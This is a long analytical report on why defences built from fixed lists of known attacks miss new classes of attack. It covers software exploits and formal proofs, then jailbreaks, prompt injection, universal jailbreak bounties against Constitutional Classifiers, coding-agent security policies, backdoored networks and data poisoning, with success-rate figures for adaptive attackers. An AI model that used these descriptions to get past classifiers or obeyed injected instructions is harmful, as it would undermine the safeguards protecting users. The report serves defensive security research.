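In C, a program can write to any address it calculates, so programmers have to get every length check right. A memory-safe language automates most of this checking. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects programs that might use memory they have already released, and it inserts checks that stop a program before it writes past the end of a buffer. These rules work against undiscovered overflows too, because they don't depend on recognising an attack.

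A list of known patterns is much weaker. In *SoK: Practical Foundations for Software Spectre Defenses*, Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues describe how Microsoft's compiler defence against Spectre, one of the first, searched for particular code patterns and missed others that were just as vulnerable. A barrier at every branch and every memory read would be safe but far too slow. The group therefore favours proofs that identify which places need protection. Anyone writing such a proof must decide what the attacker can observe and which of the processor's guesses to consider, and code that is secure under one choice may leak under another.

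Rust's guarantee also has conditions. Some work, such as controlling hardware, needs operations that the compiler can't check. Programmers put these in blocks marked "unsafe" and take responsibility for them. The rest of the program is memory-safe only if the unsafe blocks, the compiler and the hardware all work correctly. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reported that Microsoft researchers using AI tools had found memory-safety bugs in Rust's own core and standard libraries. Some of these bugs let safe code trigger undefined behaviour, which means the language's rules no longer limit what the program might do.

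### What the seL4 proofs leave out

seL4 is a small operating system kernel with unusually strong guarantees. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that its C code does exactly what its specification describes and nothing more. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* explains that this excludes whole families of mistakes, including buffer overflows, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

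seL4's developers report no such defect in about 10,000 lines of verified code after more than 15 years of testing and use. They have found small defects in every category of unverified code, such as the code that starts the kernel. This is their own account, but outside researchers had a similar experience with CompCert, a compiler that also has a proof of correctness. They spent about six years of processor time trying to make it produce wrong code. By early 2011 its latest version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no such errors.

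seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take for granted. They assume, for instance, that about 340 lines of low-level code are correct in the version for ARM processors, and that the hardware works as the model predicts. Rowhammer breaks the assumption about hardware, because it changes memory that no instruction wrote to.

Timing is a larger gap. A later proof showed that programs running on seL4 can't learn one another's secrets without permission, but it covered only the channels that appear in the model. NICTA, the Australian research centre behind the work, noted in a 2013 presentation that the theorem "doesn't cover timing channels". When Spectre became public less than five years later, the theorem was still correct, but secrets could leak anyway on an affected processor. The developers knew that timing was missing, since Kocher's attacks dated from 1995, but they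 could not have known how much an attacker would be able to send through that channel.

*Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2018) argued that operating systems should isolate programs in time as strictly as in memory. A kernel can do this by giving each program its own part of a shared cache, or by clearing the shared state before the next program runs. It also has to wait until a fixed time to start that program, so that the time spent clearing reveals nothing.

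Sison reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the PC and ARM processors the group tested had no instruction for clearing some of this state, so the kernel could not close every timing channel on them. An experimental processor developed with ETH Zürich has the missing features. In 2026, 13 years after the original theorem, the group was still working on a proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks, and the proof will apply only to hardware with those features. Sison also reports that although the kernel meets its formal specification, nobody has yet proved that the specification matches what a programmer would expect from reading the manual.

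### Padding oracles

Cryptographers ran into the same problem. In 1997 Mihir Bellare and colleagues proved that CBC, a common way of encrypting long messages, keeps them secret if the underlying cipher is sound. The attacker in their model could choose messages and see the encrypted versions.

CBC works on blocks of a fixed size, so the sender fills up the last block with *padding*, which the receiver checks after decrypting. Many servers returned an error if the padding was wrong. The attacker in the model never received these errors, but a real attacker could send altered messages and learn a little from each error. Serge Vaudenay described this padding oracle attack in 2002.

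A second proof had a similar gap. SSL, which then protected most secure websites, both encrypted messages and checked them for tampering. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the order in which SSL did these two steps was safe with CBC, although it was unsafe in general, but his proof left out padding. In 2003 Vaudenay and three colleagues recovered an email password from a connection of this type. The server encrypted its error messages, so they instead used the fact that it took slightly longer to reject some altered messages than others.

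The mathematics was correct in all these cases, including seL4. The mistake was relying on it where attackers could observe more than the model allowed. A proof therefore replaces a closed set of attacks with a closed set of what attackers can do and see. The second set is usually smaller and easier to check, but it can also be incomplete.

### Weird machines

*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes an exploit as a program for a *weird machine*, a machine that the designers didn't know they had built. The attacker looks for inputs that change the system's internal state in unplanned ways, works out what basic operations these changes provide, and combines them into a program. In return-oriented programming, for example, the instructions are gadgets.

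In this account, an exploit is a kind of proof that the system can do something people thought impossible. "Successful exploitation is always evidence of someone's incorrect assumptions," the group writes. This claim resembles the assumption test for new classes, but it applies to every exploit, however ordinary.

Thomas Dullien, who helped build the first Rowhammer attacks, made the idea precise in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). He starts from the *intended machine*, which consists of the states the designer had in mind and the permitted moves between them. A program imitates this machine on a general-purpose computer, which has vastly more states. Some of the computer's states represent an intended state, and others are normal steps from one intended state to the next. All the rest are *weird states*.

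A programming mistake or a hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state, one the program wasn't written to handle. The program keeps applying its ordinary steps to that state, and each new input from the attacker acts as an instruction for a "weird machine". An exploit is a program for the weird machine that violates a security property of the intended machine.

Dullien also showed that a system can be impossible to exploit, even for an attacker who can corrupt its memory. The example is a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with a password, and releases each one only to someone who sends its password. There are about 4.3 billion possible passwords, and an attacker should have no better method than guessing. Dullien then lets the attacker pause the program once, at any moment, and flip any one bit of its memory outside the processor's registers.

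He wrote two versions of the server. One keeps its passwords and secrets in a simple table. The other uses linked lists, in which each entry also holds the address of the next one. A flipped bit in an address can make the program treat one kind of data as another, and an attacker can then extract somebody else's secret with ordinary requests.

In the table version, flipping a bit barely helps the attacker. The flip can alter, remove or duplicate an entry, but Dullien proves that an attacker who can't flip bits could learn just as much by sending at most 10,000 extra requests. Those requests improve the chance of guessing a password by no more than about one in 430,000.

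Dullien could prove this because he had specified exactly what the server should do, what would count as a breach, and what the attacker could change. The choice of data structure also mattered. The proof doesn't cover a second flipped bit, and it relies on two claims about the code that he calls easy to verify but doesn't prove. The program is only 45 lines long. Dullien points out that programmers often work from an incomplete specification or none at all, and nobody has written a complete one for a language model.

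He expects most complex software to be exploitable once an attacker can put it into a weird state. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, goes further and argues that "no set of discrete countermeasures would suffice" against attackers who reuse a system's own mechanisms, at least without a much better theory of how those mechanisms interact. This seems right for defences that each block one known method. Dullien's server shows that a guarantee is possible when somebody designs for it, though so far only on a very small scale.

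In *proof-carrying code*, an untrusted program arrives with a proof that it obeys a policy, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (Vanegue, 2014) describes how unintended computation, known as a weird machine, can remain possible when the proof doesn't capture enough of what the program can do.

### A few primitives, unlimited attacks

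A defender who knows every instruction of a weird machine still can't list every program for it. Even a calculator with only two buttons, "add 2" and "double", allows 1,024 different sequences of ten presses and more than a billion sequences of 30. Without a limit on presses, the number of sequences is unlimited.

Suppose the calculator must never show 100. There are 786 ways to get there, so blocking the few that people have already tried leaves most of them open. A check can block all of them by stopping the calculator just before it shows 100. Removing the "add 2" button also works, because the display then goes from 64 to 128, but removing "double" doesn't, because somebody can still reach 100 by pressing "add 2" 49 times.

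The defender can also prove things about sequences that nobody has tried. Both buttons turn an even number into another even number, so the calculator can never show an odd one. This proof covers infinitely many sequences, but only if the list of buttons is complete. If the calculator has a hidden "halve" button, pressing it once turns 2 into 1.

For the same reason, Dullien prefers protections that detect a corrupted state and stop the program, however the attacker reached that state. Blocking one way of programming a weird machine is like banning one expression in a programming language. Unless the expression is essential, the attacker only has to find a substitute once and can then reuse it against the same target.

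Real systems are harder to defend than the calculator because nobody starts with a list of the operations an attacker can use. Attackers and defenders both have to discover a weird machine's instructions by experiment. Bratus and colleagues also note a mathematical limit. A computer can check whether two programs interpret every input the same way if the input format is simple enough, but beyond a certain complexity no general method exists. Request smuggling depends on servers interpreting the same request differently, so a simpler format can be a better defence than a longer list of suspicious requests.

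### Why a quiet record can't settle it

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can show that a list of attacks is complete, however long a defender uses it without a surprise. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but the absence of one doesn't show that it is secure, because the attack may not have happened yet. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident. That record doesn't prove the password safe or refute the claim that it will be guessed one day.

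The argument applies directly to closed sets. One attack from outside a list can refute the claim that defending against everything on it is enough, but no number of years without such an attack can prove the claim. The claim that every item on the list is *necessary* cannot even be refuted, because somebody would have to observe that a system is secure without one of the items, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Lists of defences therefore tend to grow, since a new attack is a reason to add an item but no observation is a reason to remove one.

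The argument still partly applies to formal proofs. Herley distinguishes assumptions about what attackers can't do from assumptions about what they can do. If defenders wrongly assume that attackers can't do something, a successful attack will reveal the error, as the padding oracles did. But if defenders wrongly assume that attackers can do something, nothing will ever reveal the error, and defenders will continue to maintain protection they don't need.

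Herley's objection is a strong argument against certainty but a weaker one against estimates, because it applies to claims about an unlimited future. He accepts that a claim with a time limit can be tested. One such claim is that no new class of attack will appear in the next three years, which has a probability of 45% based on the moderate total in the historical count. We can use the record to estimate roughly how often lists of attacks have failed, though not to show that a list is complete.

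### Memory safety on Android

The best reply to Herley is that defenders have largely closed some classes of attack in practice. They had a reason to expect the attacks to become impossible and then measured what happened, rather than just waiting to see whether attacks stopped. Herley allows for this kind of evidence, because a claim that a defence measurably improves outcomes can be tested and found false.

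Google has been writing a growing share of Android's new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages while leaving much of the old code in place. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety flaws fell from more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the drop in share was not merely the result of an increase in other flaws.

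Google found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of close to 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on one case is very uncertain, but the top of the 95% range is only about 1.1 per million lines, still some 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage somewhat, because the Rust code is newer and people have had less time to find its flaws, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of this size.

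The one case was a buffer overflow in an unsafe part of a program that reads image files, and Google fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, had placed forbidden areas around the buffer, so an overflow would have hit one and crashed the program instead of silently corrupting its data. Dullien recommends this type of protection, and it worked in code that the language's own guarantee did not cover.

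The bugs Bae reported in Rust's libraries are a reason for caution, since AI tools may find more. But maintainers can fix a flaw in a shared library in one place, which is easier than fixing thousands of separate mistakes. Google is closing off memory corruption on Android but hasn't finished, because it is still adding C++ code and much of the old code remains.

Closing one class of attack doesn't prevent the others. More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory-safety bugs. Even a class with a complete remedy can persist for decades if people don't apply it, as SQL injection has.

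## How AI defences fare against attacks they were not built for

A memory-safe language stops overflows that nobody has discovered yet. Nobody has a comparable rule that covers all the inputs to an image classifier or a language model. Developers therefore mostly collect examples of attacks, train a model to withstand them, and hope this also protects it against others. Researchers can test this by leaving some known attacks out of training and trying them afterwards.

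### Where AI defences assume a closed set

The oldest case is the defence of image classifiers, programs that identify what is in a picture. In 2013 researchers reported that changes too small for people to notice could make a classifier misidentify a picture. A picture altered this way is called an *adversarial example*. The standard defence, *adversarial training*, adds such pictures to the training data, so the developer has to decide which changes to include.

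The most common choice, written L∞, lets every pixel value change by up to a small amount ε. Another, L2, limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a picture with 10,000 pixel values, changing each value by 2 gives an L∞ size of 2 and an L2 size of 200. Changing a single value by 200 gives the same L2 size but an L∞ size of 200, so a defence built for L∞ changes of up to 2 doesn't cover it.

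Each of these sets contains a vast number of possible changes, and some defences come with a mathematical guarantee that covers all of them. Both sets leave out most of the changes that fog or a slight warp makes to a picture. Kang, Sun and colleagues complain in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) that much of the literature still treats L∞ tests as comprehensive.

Filters for language models often have a list of topics. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) compares several defences by the number of categories written into them. Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter has 14 hazard categories. AGrail has three general criteria and writes further checks for each action. TaskShield has no categories and compares each instruction with the task the user set.

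Developers who use a test suite as a pass mark are checking a defence against a fixed list of attacks. Kang and colleagues warn that their suite cannot guarantee that a defence will withstand every conceivable attack. They also ask developers not to train on its attacks, because a high score would then no longer show that a defence copes with unfamiliar ones.

The best-known threat lists have modest aims. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is meant to give a "rapidly developing" field a common language. It covers types of machine learning, stages of a system's life, and attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, according to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). Almost any attack fits somewhere in such a scheme, as almost any flaw did in the 1994 taxonomy by Landwehr and colleagues, so an attack can be listed even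 if no defence against it exists. The details also change quickly. Finadium's *NIST finalizes guidelines for adversarial attacks on AI systems* reports that NIST updated and restructured the part on generative AI after the January 2024 edition.

MITRE's ATLAS, a counterpart of ATT&CK for AI systems, collects techniques from real incidents and researchers' demonstrations. MITRE keeps adding to it. Neither MITRE nor NIST claims that its list is complete, so a developer who treats either one as a complete checklist is assuming more than its publisher claims.

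### Image classifiers and unforeseen changes

Kang and colleagues trained 48 classifiers on pictures from 100 categories, using eight kinds of change to the pictures. They reserved six of the eight to test defences built against the usual L∞ and L2 changes. The six included simulated fog, simulated snow and warping, and four were new.

The score compares each defence with one built for the attack being tested. For each attack, the researchers added up a classifier's accuracy at six strengths, divided the total by the sum of the best accuracies they could get by training on that attack, and multiplied by 100. If a classifier names 30% of foggy pictures correctly and the best fog-trained one names 60%, the first scores 50. The last column below averages the scores for the six reserved attacks.

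| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against L∞ | Average score against the six reserved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, best result | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2 together, best result | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Some protection carried over to unfamiliar attacks. The best L2 training raised the average from 14.0 to 50.7, about half of what a purpose-built defence would achieve. Training on both familiar attacks took twice as much computing power as L2 training alone and added only 0.2 points.

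The L∞ rows are more worrying because, as ε rose from 4 to 16, the score against the familiar attack rose by 17 points while the average score against the reserved attacks fell by almost 5. A developer who tested only against the familiar attack would have picked the defence that did worse on average against the reserved ones.

Unlike adversarial training, AugMix doesn't use any attacks. It mixes random, ordinary alterations into the training pictures, which raised the average of a comparable classifier from 13.2 to 23.2 without making it less accurate on unaltered pictures. L2 training gave a larger gain.

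All six reserved attacks break the same assumption, that a classifier which labels one picture correctly will also correctly label another in which people see the same thing. Under the working definition they are variants, not new classes. The defences therefore became much less effective against attacks far less novel than return-oriented programming or Spectre.

### A coding agent's security instructions

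SkillShield, published in August 2026, protects *coding agents*, language models that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Wu and colleagues had a model study known attacks and write a security policy of at most 10,000 characters, which they put in the agent's standing instructions. They split RedCode, a public set of harmful tasks, using half to develop the policies and the other half to test them.

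RedCode sorts its harmful commands by mechanism into 27 "threat classes", which are much narrower than the attack classes in the historical count.

Without a defence, an average of 67.4% of the harmful commands succeeded across six language models. A single policy covering every category reduced this to 43.6%, about the same as Llama Guard 3 at 42.7%. Policies written for one category each, and tested only on that category, reduced it to 14.5%. When the policies were based on the agent's recorded failures instead, the rates were 40.1% for the single policy and 10.1% for the one-category policies.

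To test unfamiliar attacks, the group removed one category at a time from the source material and tested the resulting policy on the missing category. They did this with one model, DeepSeek V3.2:

| Policy | Harmful commands that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| Covers every category except the one tested | 43.9% |
| Covers every category | 34.1% or 52.7%, depending on how it was written |
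| Covers only the category tested | 6.0% or 3.8%, depending on how it was written |

The policy clearly helped against categories it had never covered. Its result of 43.9% lies between the two results for policies that did cover them, so how a policy was written mattered at least as much as whether it covered the category. A policy written for exactly the right attack was about ten times as effective, but defenders can use one only if they know in advance which attack is coming.

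Part of the broad policy's weakness came from the way it was written. The researchers also made policies that each covered several related categories, and 36.2% of attacks succeeded against these. When they instead joined the single-category policies together and cut the result to the same length, the figure fell to 26.5%. Much of the loss therefore came from the model dropping useful details as it rewrote the policies to merge the categories, and not only from the length limit.

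The group also reworded the harmful requests in two ways that the policies had never covered. In the less favourable case, 31.2% of attacks succeeded against the single-category policies, compared with 43.2% for Llama Guard 3. The broad policy no longer matched Llama Guard 3, and one version of it let 47.8% of attacks through.

Results for Prompt Guard 2, another filter in the comparison, depended heavily on the choice of test. Only 0.2% of attacks succeeded with one of the rewordings, which closely matched a pattern the filter recognises, but 67.6% succeeded when the same harmful requests were written in plain language.

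Llama Guard 3, which has a closed list of categories, was the strongest of the five existing defences in the comparison, ahead of TaskShield. Defences without such a list did worse, so a closed list can still be the best defence available even though it is incomplete.

### Unfamiliar attacks and adaptive attackers

Wu and colleagues finalised their rewordings before the test and did not adjust them to beat SkillShield. They say attacks tuned to the exact policy need a separate evaluation. An *adaptive attacker* would study the defence and use failed attempts to revise the next one.

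An attack can be unfamiliar without being adaptive, and vice versa. In the image experiment, the reserved kinds of change were unfamiliar to most of the defences. The attacks were also partly adaptive, because the researchers adjusted each picture over 200 steps to fool the particular classifier. But they had chosen the kinds of change beforehand, whereas a real attacker could also look for the kind that worked best against that classifier.

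Suppose a filter stops 99% of the attempts in a fixed test. If each new attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100) and a 95% chance in 300. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker may do better by learning from each failure, and will do worse by repeating an idea that has no chance of working. A successful attack may also be reusable, just as a software exploit can be reused against every copy of a program.

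Studies have generally found that attackers who can adapt usually get past defences that did well against fixed attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from this expectation.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The most extensive published tests with adaptive attackers are of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters designed to stop *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The tests focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic worries most about *universal* jailbreaks, single strategies that work for nearly every question on a dangerous subject, because someone without expertise would need answers to many questions.

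In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution" that describes permitted and forbidden content. They used language models to turn it into training examples for classifiers, then varied the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

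The training examples include known attacks, but the second classifier checks what the model is about to reveal, regardless of how the user elicited it. This resembles the protections Dullien prefers, which stop a program once it is in a corrupted state, whatever the cause. However, the classifier can only estimate whether a text is dangerous, while a computer can check exactly whether a memory address is forbidden.

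In the first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions, even when answers counted with only half the detail an unprotected model would give. At full detail, no report contained more than five. But the prototype was far too strict to use, because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

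The group then built a more practical version and tested it automatically. Like the attackers in the previous section, they composed attempts from primitives, which can be combined in unlimited ways. They reserved 5,681 attempts made from primitives and alterations not used in training. The system blocked 14% of these attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. The test wasn't entirely blind, because the group had chosen the classifiers' cut-off points using its collection of jailbreaks, apparently including the reserved ones.

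Human attackers did better than the attacks in the fixed test. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public demonstration in February 2025 in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a protected model. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. Anthropic points out that its automatic grader gave participants faster feedback than a real attacker would have. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a company watching for attacks could have responded.

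The demonstration doesn't seem to have produced a new class of attack. The strategies that Anthropic lists as most successful were all kinds that people had already tried on the prototype. A defence trained on known techniques can therefore still fail against other versions of them.

### The successor system

Further testing found two kinds of attack that could get past the first generation. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, part of the weakness was that the system judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss a harmful exchange if neither looked harmful on its own.

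Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. The existing request classifier worked well in this role without special training. The improvement came from showing the classifier more of the exchange, not from giving it a longer list of attacks. The final system also has a *probe*, a test that uses little compute to check the model's internal calculations for signs of harmful content. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to the full classifier.

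In the results below, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a protected model to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. A universal jailbreak gets it to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
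| Two classifiers, the cheaper one first | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty, but outside experts found some |
| Final system, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The final system also refused only 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. It is probably more robust than the first generation, but the bounty alone is weak evidence of that. If the final system were no better, testers would have found about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 32% chance of finding none. They would also have had about a 12% chance of finding no more than one high-risk vulnerability. These figures assume the attempts were independent and equally skilful, which they weren't.

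The third row is a reason for caution. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak of that system, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty measures only what its participants can do in the time they have. The 1,736 hours spent on the final system are also fewer than those spent on the 2025 prototype or the public demonstration.

A jailbreak that gets past the filter may also make the model's advice worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had evaded the first generation while a model answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

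Anthropic has continued testing later models, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a bounty that now runs continuously. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the company reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak, according to the technology site XOOMAR. Somebody claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denies the claim. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also chose a wider safety margin, which blocks some harmless requests.

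Nearly all of these results come from Anthropic, which sells the models that the classifiers protect, but it has published failures as well as successes. It doesn't claim that the list of attacks is complete. In 2025 it wrote that new techniques might defeat the classifiers, recommended using other defences alongside them, and expected to update the constitution as new attacks appeared.

### What AI researchers have called new

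AI researchers have also announced or named attacks as new in kind. The main ones since 2013 are:

- Adversarial examples, 2013
- Model extraction, 2016
- Membership inference, 2016
- Backdoored neural networks, 2017
- Prompt injection, 2022
- Jailbreaks of chatbots, 2022
- Indirect prompt injection, 2023
- Data poisoning of large models, 2023

Adversarial examples are the strongest candidate for a new class of attack. Developers in many fields had assumed a model that does well on ordinary inputs would also do well on inputs that look the same to people, and no existing defence stopped the attack. But spammers were already rewording messages to get past filters, and researchers had analysed that contest by 2004. A reader who considers spam the same problem would date the class earlier.

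The historical count left out adversarial examples because it covered only attacks on computers, not attacks on a model's judgement. That distinction is hard to defend now that models run commands, and the count already includes prompt injection. Including adversarial examples would add one class to the moderate total and have the same small effect on the three-year chance as counting Shared-Parser Confusion.

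The moderate total includes prompt injection, but the strict total merges it with SQL injection. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions come from something the model reads, such as a web page, instead of from the user. This is far more dangerous for an agent that reads other people's documents, but it is best counted as a technique within the same class because it breaks the same assumption, that the model treats the text it processes only as text.

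Jailbreaks are harder to classify as new or old. Anthropic's 2025 post treats them as a problem that researchers described more than ten years earlier, which makes them a later form of adversarial example. That seems right, because in both cases training produces the intended behaviour on familiar inputs and an attacker finds an input where it fails. The consequences are new, since a jailbroken model can explain how to make a weapon, whereas a fooled image classifier only mislabels a picture.

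The other four look like old classes in a new setting. A backdoored network behaves normally until it receives a trigger that somebody planted during training, much like Karger and Schell's trap door of 1974. The network is harder to inspect than a program because nobody can read its behaviour from its numbers as a programmer reads code. Poisoning a large model's training data is also a supply-chain compromise, with web pages in place of software packages. Researchers had poisoned smaller models before 2013.

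Membership inference means finding out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and it is closely related to the problem that database researchers studied in the 1970s. Model extraction is a form of reverse engineering that copies a model by asking it many questions.

On this reading, two of the eight names are new classes of attack, a rate of 0.14 a year from 2013 to 2026. Two events are too few for a reliable rate, and the 95% range of 0.02 to 0.52 a year includes the historical rate of 0.26.

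## What the rate implies for AI defences that rely on a fixed list

The historical record gives slightly better than even odds of at least one new class of attack in the next three years. Whether this should worry somebody who runs a chatbot or an AI agent depends on an argument with four premises:

1. New classes of attack arrive at a rate high enough to plan for.
2. AI systems resemble older computer systems in whatever made those attacks possible.
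3. A defence built on a fixed list doesn't stop an attack from a new class.
4. Attackers can do great harm before anyone repairs the defence.

The count of classes supports the first premise. Even the low end of the range for the strict total, 0.07 a year, is about one new class every 14 years. The other premises are more open to dispute.

### How far AI systems resemble older ones

Like SQL injection, prompt injection lets an attacker's data act as instructions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that defenders dealt with older attacks of this kind by changing the structure of the system rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input. This worked for SQL because its grammar lets a database tell a command from a value. But a language model receives its developer's instructions,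 the user's request and a stranger's web page as one stream of text, and its training makes it follow instructions wherever they appear.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. David C explains that a model only predicts the next piece of text and that nothing inside it separates data from instructions, so developers may never prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection. David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can trick into misusing its authority.

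Both accounts support the argument against fixed lists. AI developers have made the same kind of mistaken assumption as earlier developers, and have fewer ways to correct it. MySQL had prepared statements about six years after the first description of SQL injection, but David C dates the peak of the attacks to around 2010. More than four years after Willison named prompt injection, nobody has found an equivalent remedy inside the model.

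The historical rate itself applies less well to AI defences. Six of the 15 classes in the moderate total exploit hardware or cryptography, which a filter for a chatbot's answers is not meant to protect. The two new classes from AI research since 2013 give a lower rate of 0.14 a year, with an even wider margin of error.

### What a fixed list misses

A defence that relies on a fixed list can give some protection against unlisted attacks. Image classifiers and coding agents kept part of their protection when researchers tried attacks that the defences had not covered. But a longer list doesn't reliably give broader protection.

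*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small language model. One tool produced 7,132 working prompt injections and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies, using 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. The eight-task gap could be partly luck, but the copy trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried.

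This is probably because an attack tool finds a trick that works and then repeats it in new words. Both tools checked for variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, and one tool passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A list with thousands of entries can therefore contain only a handful of techniques.

Fixed lists also fail against known classes of attack. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and others of 12 published defences, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations. Attackers who adapted to the defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They used prompt injection, a known class, so a developer has reason to distrust a fixed list however often new classes appear.

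### The case for fixed lists

Most real attackers reuse old methods, and a good list stops many of them. Stone found that only two of the 58 zero-day exploits of 2021 stood out as novel. Attacks on AI agents look similar. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all through the same flaw. However, the success of all four attacks shows that the flaw was still unsolved, even though it was familiar.

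A fixed list is often cheap, and it can be good enough where each failure does little harm. Suppose a filter stops 99% of 10,000 attempts a year, and each of the 100 that get through costs $50. The yearly loss is $5,000, and a more elaborate defence might cost more than it saved.

The calculation changes if one of those 100 successes could cost $10 million. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

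An attacker can also keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Repeated attempts raised the success rate, though by less than if they had been independent.

A fixed list is reasonable for a system that faces casual attackers and can tolerate a failure, but it is a poor choice as the only defence of a system that a government or criminal group has good reason to attack.

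### Where AI differs from older software

New classes of attack might arrive faster in AI than the historical rate suggests, partly because the field is young. The burst of new classes in the late 1990s came partly from the web, which was new then, and AI agents may now be at a similar stage.

Language models also accept almost any text, and nobody has written a complete specification of how they should respond to it. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase them in infinitely many ways. Rephrasing mostly produces variants, though, so it affects the work of maintaining a list more than the rate of new classes. New tools and memory seem more likely to bring new classes, since designers can make new wrong assumptions about each addition. Constantin describes attacks ranging from one on Claude for Chrome, a browser agent, to poisoned memory.

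Machine search could raise the rate further, as Kettle's experiment suggests. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model could test an injection in a simulator, see the agent's full reasoning, and revise the attack before submitting it. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. Under the working definition, the discovery is at most a new technique, though OpenAI calls it "a new class of prompt-injection attacks".

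AI companies can repair some systems much faster than older software makers could. OpenAI retrained its agent against the new attacks and sent the update to all Atlas users, whereas some Android phones have gone more than a year without a fix that Linux already had. A company that hosts its own model can also log how the model uses its tools. David C recommends this because attackers will probably need several tries to perfect an injection, and the failed tool calls may reveal the attack.

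These advantages have limits. OpenAI doesn't report how long its repair took, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Retraining stops particular attacks but doesn't remove the weakness behind them, and OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Fast repair helps most with hosted systems whose mistakes can be undone.

### How much a new class might cost

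A rough estimate of exposure multiplies three numbers:

Expected loss per year = new classes per year × time to detect and repair × loss per unit of time

The table applies this to two hypothetical systems, a chatbot and an agent. The chatbot answers customers' questions, and its owner can repair it within days. The agent has lasting access to a company's email, files and payments, so an intruder may go unnoticed for months. The rate of 0.26 new classes a year comes from the historical count, and every other input is invented.

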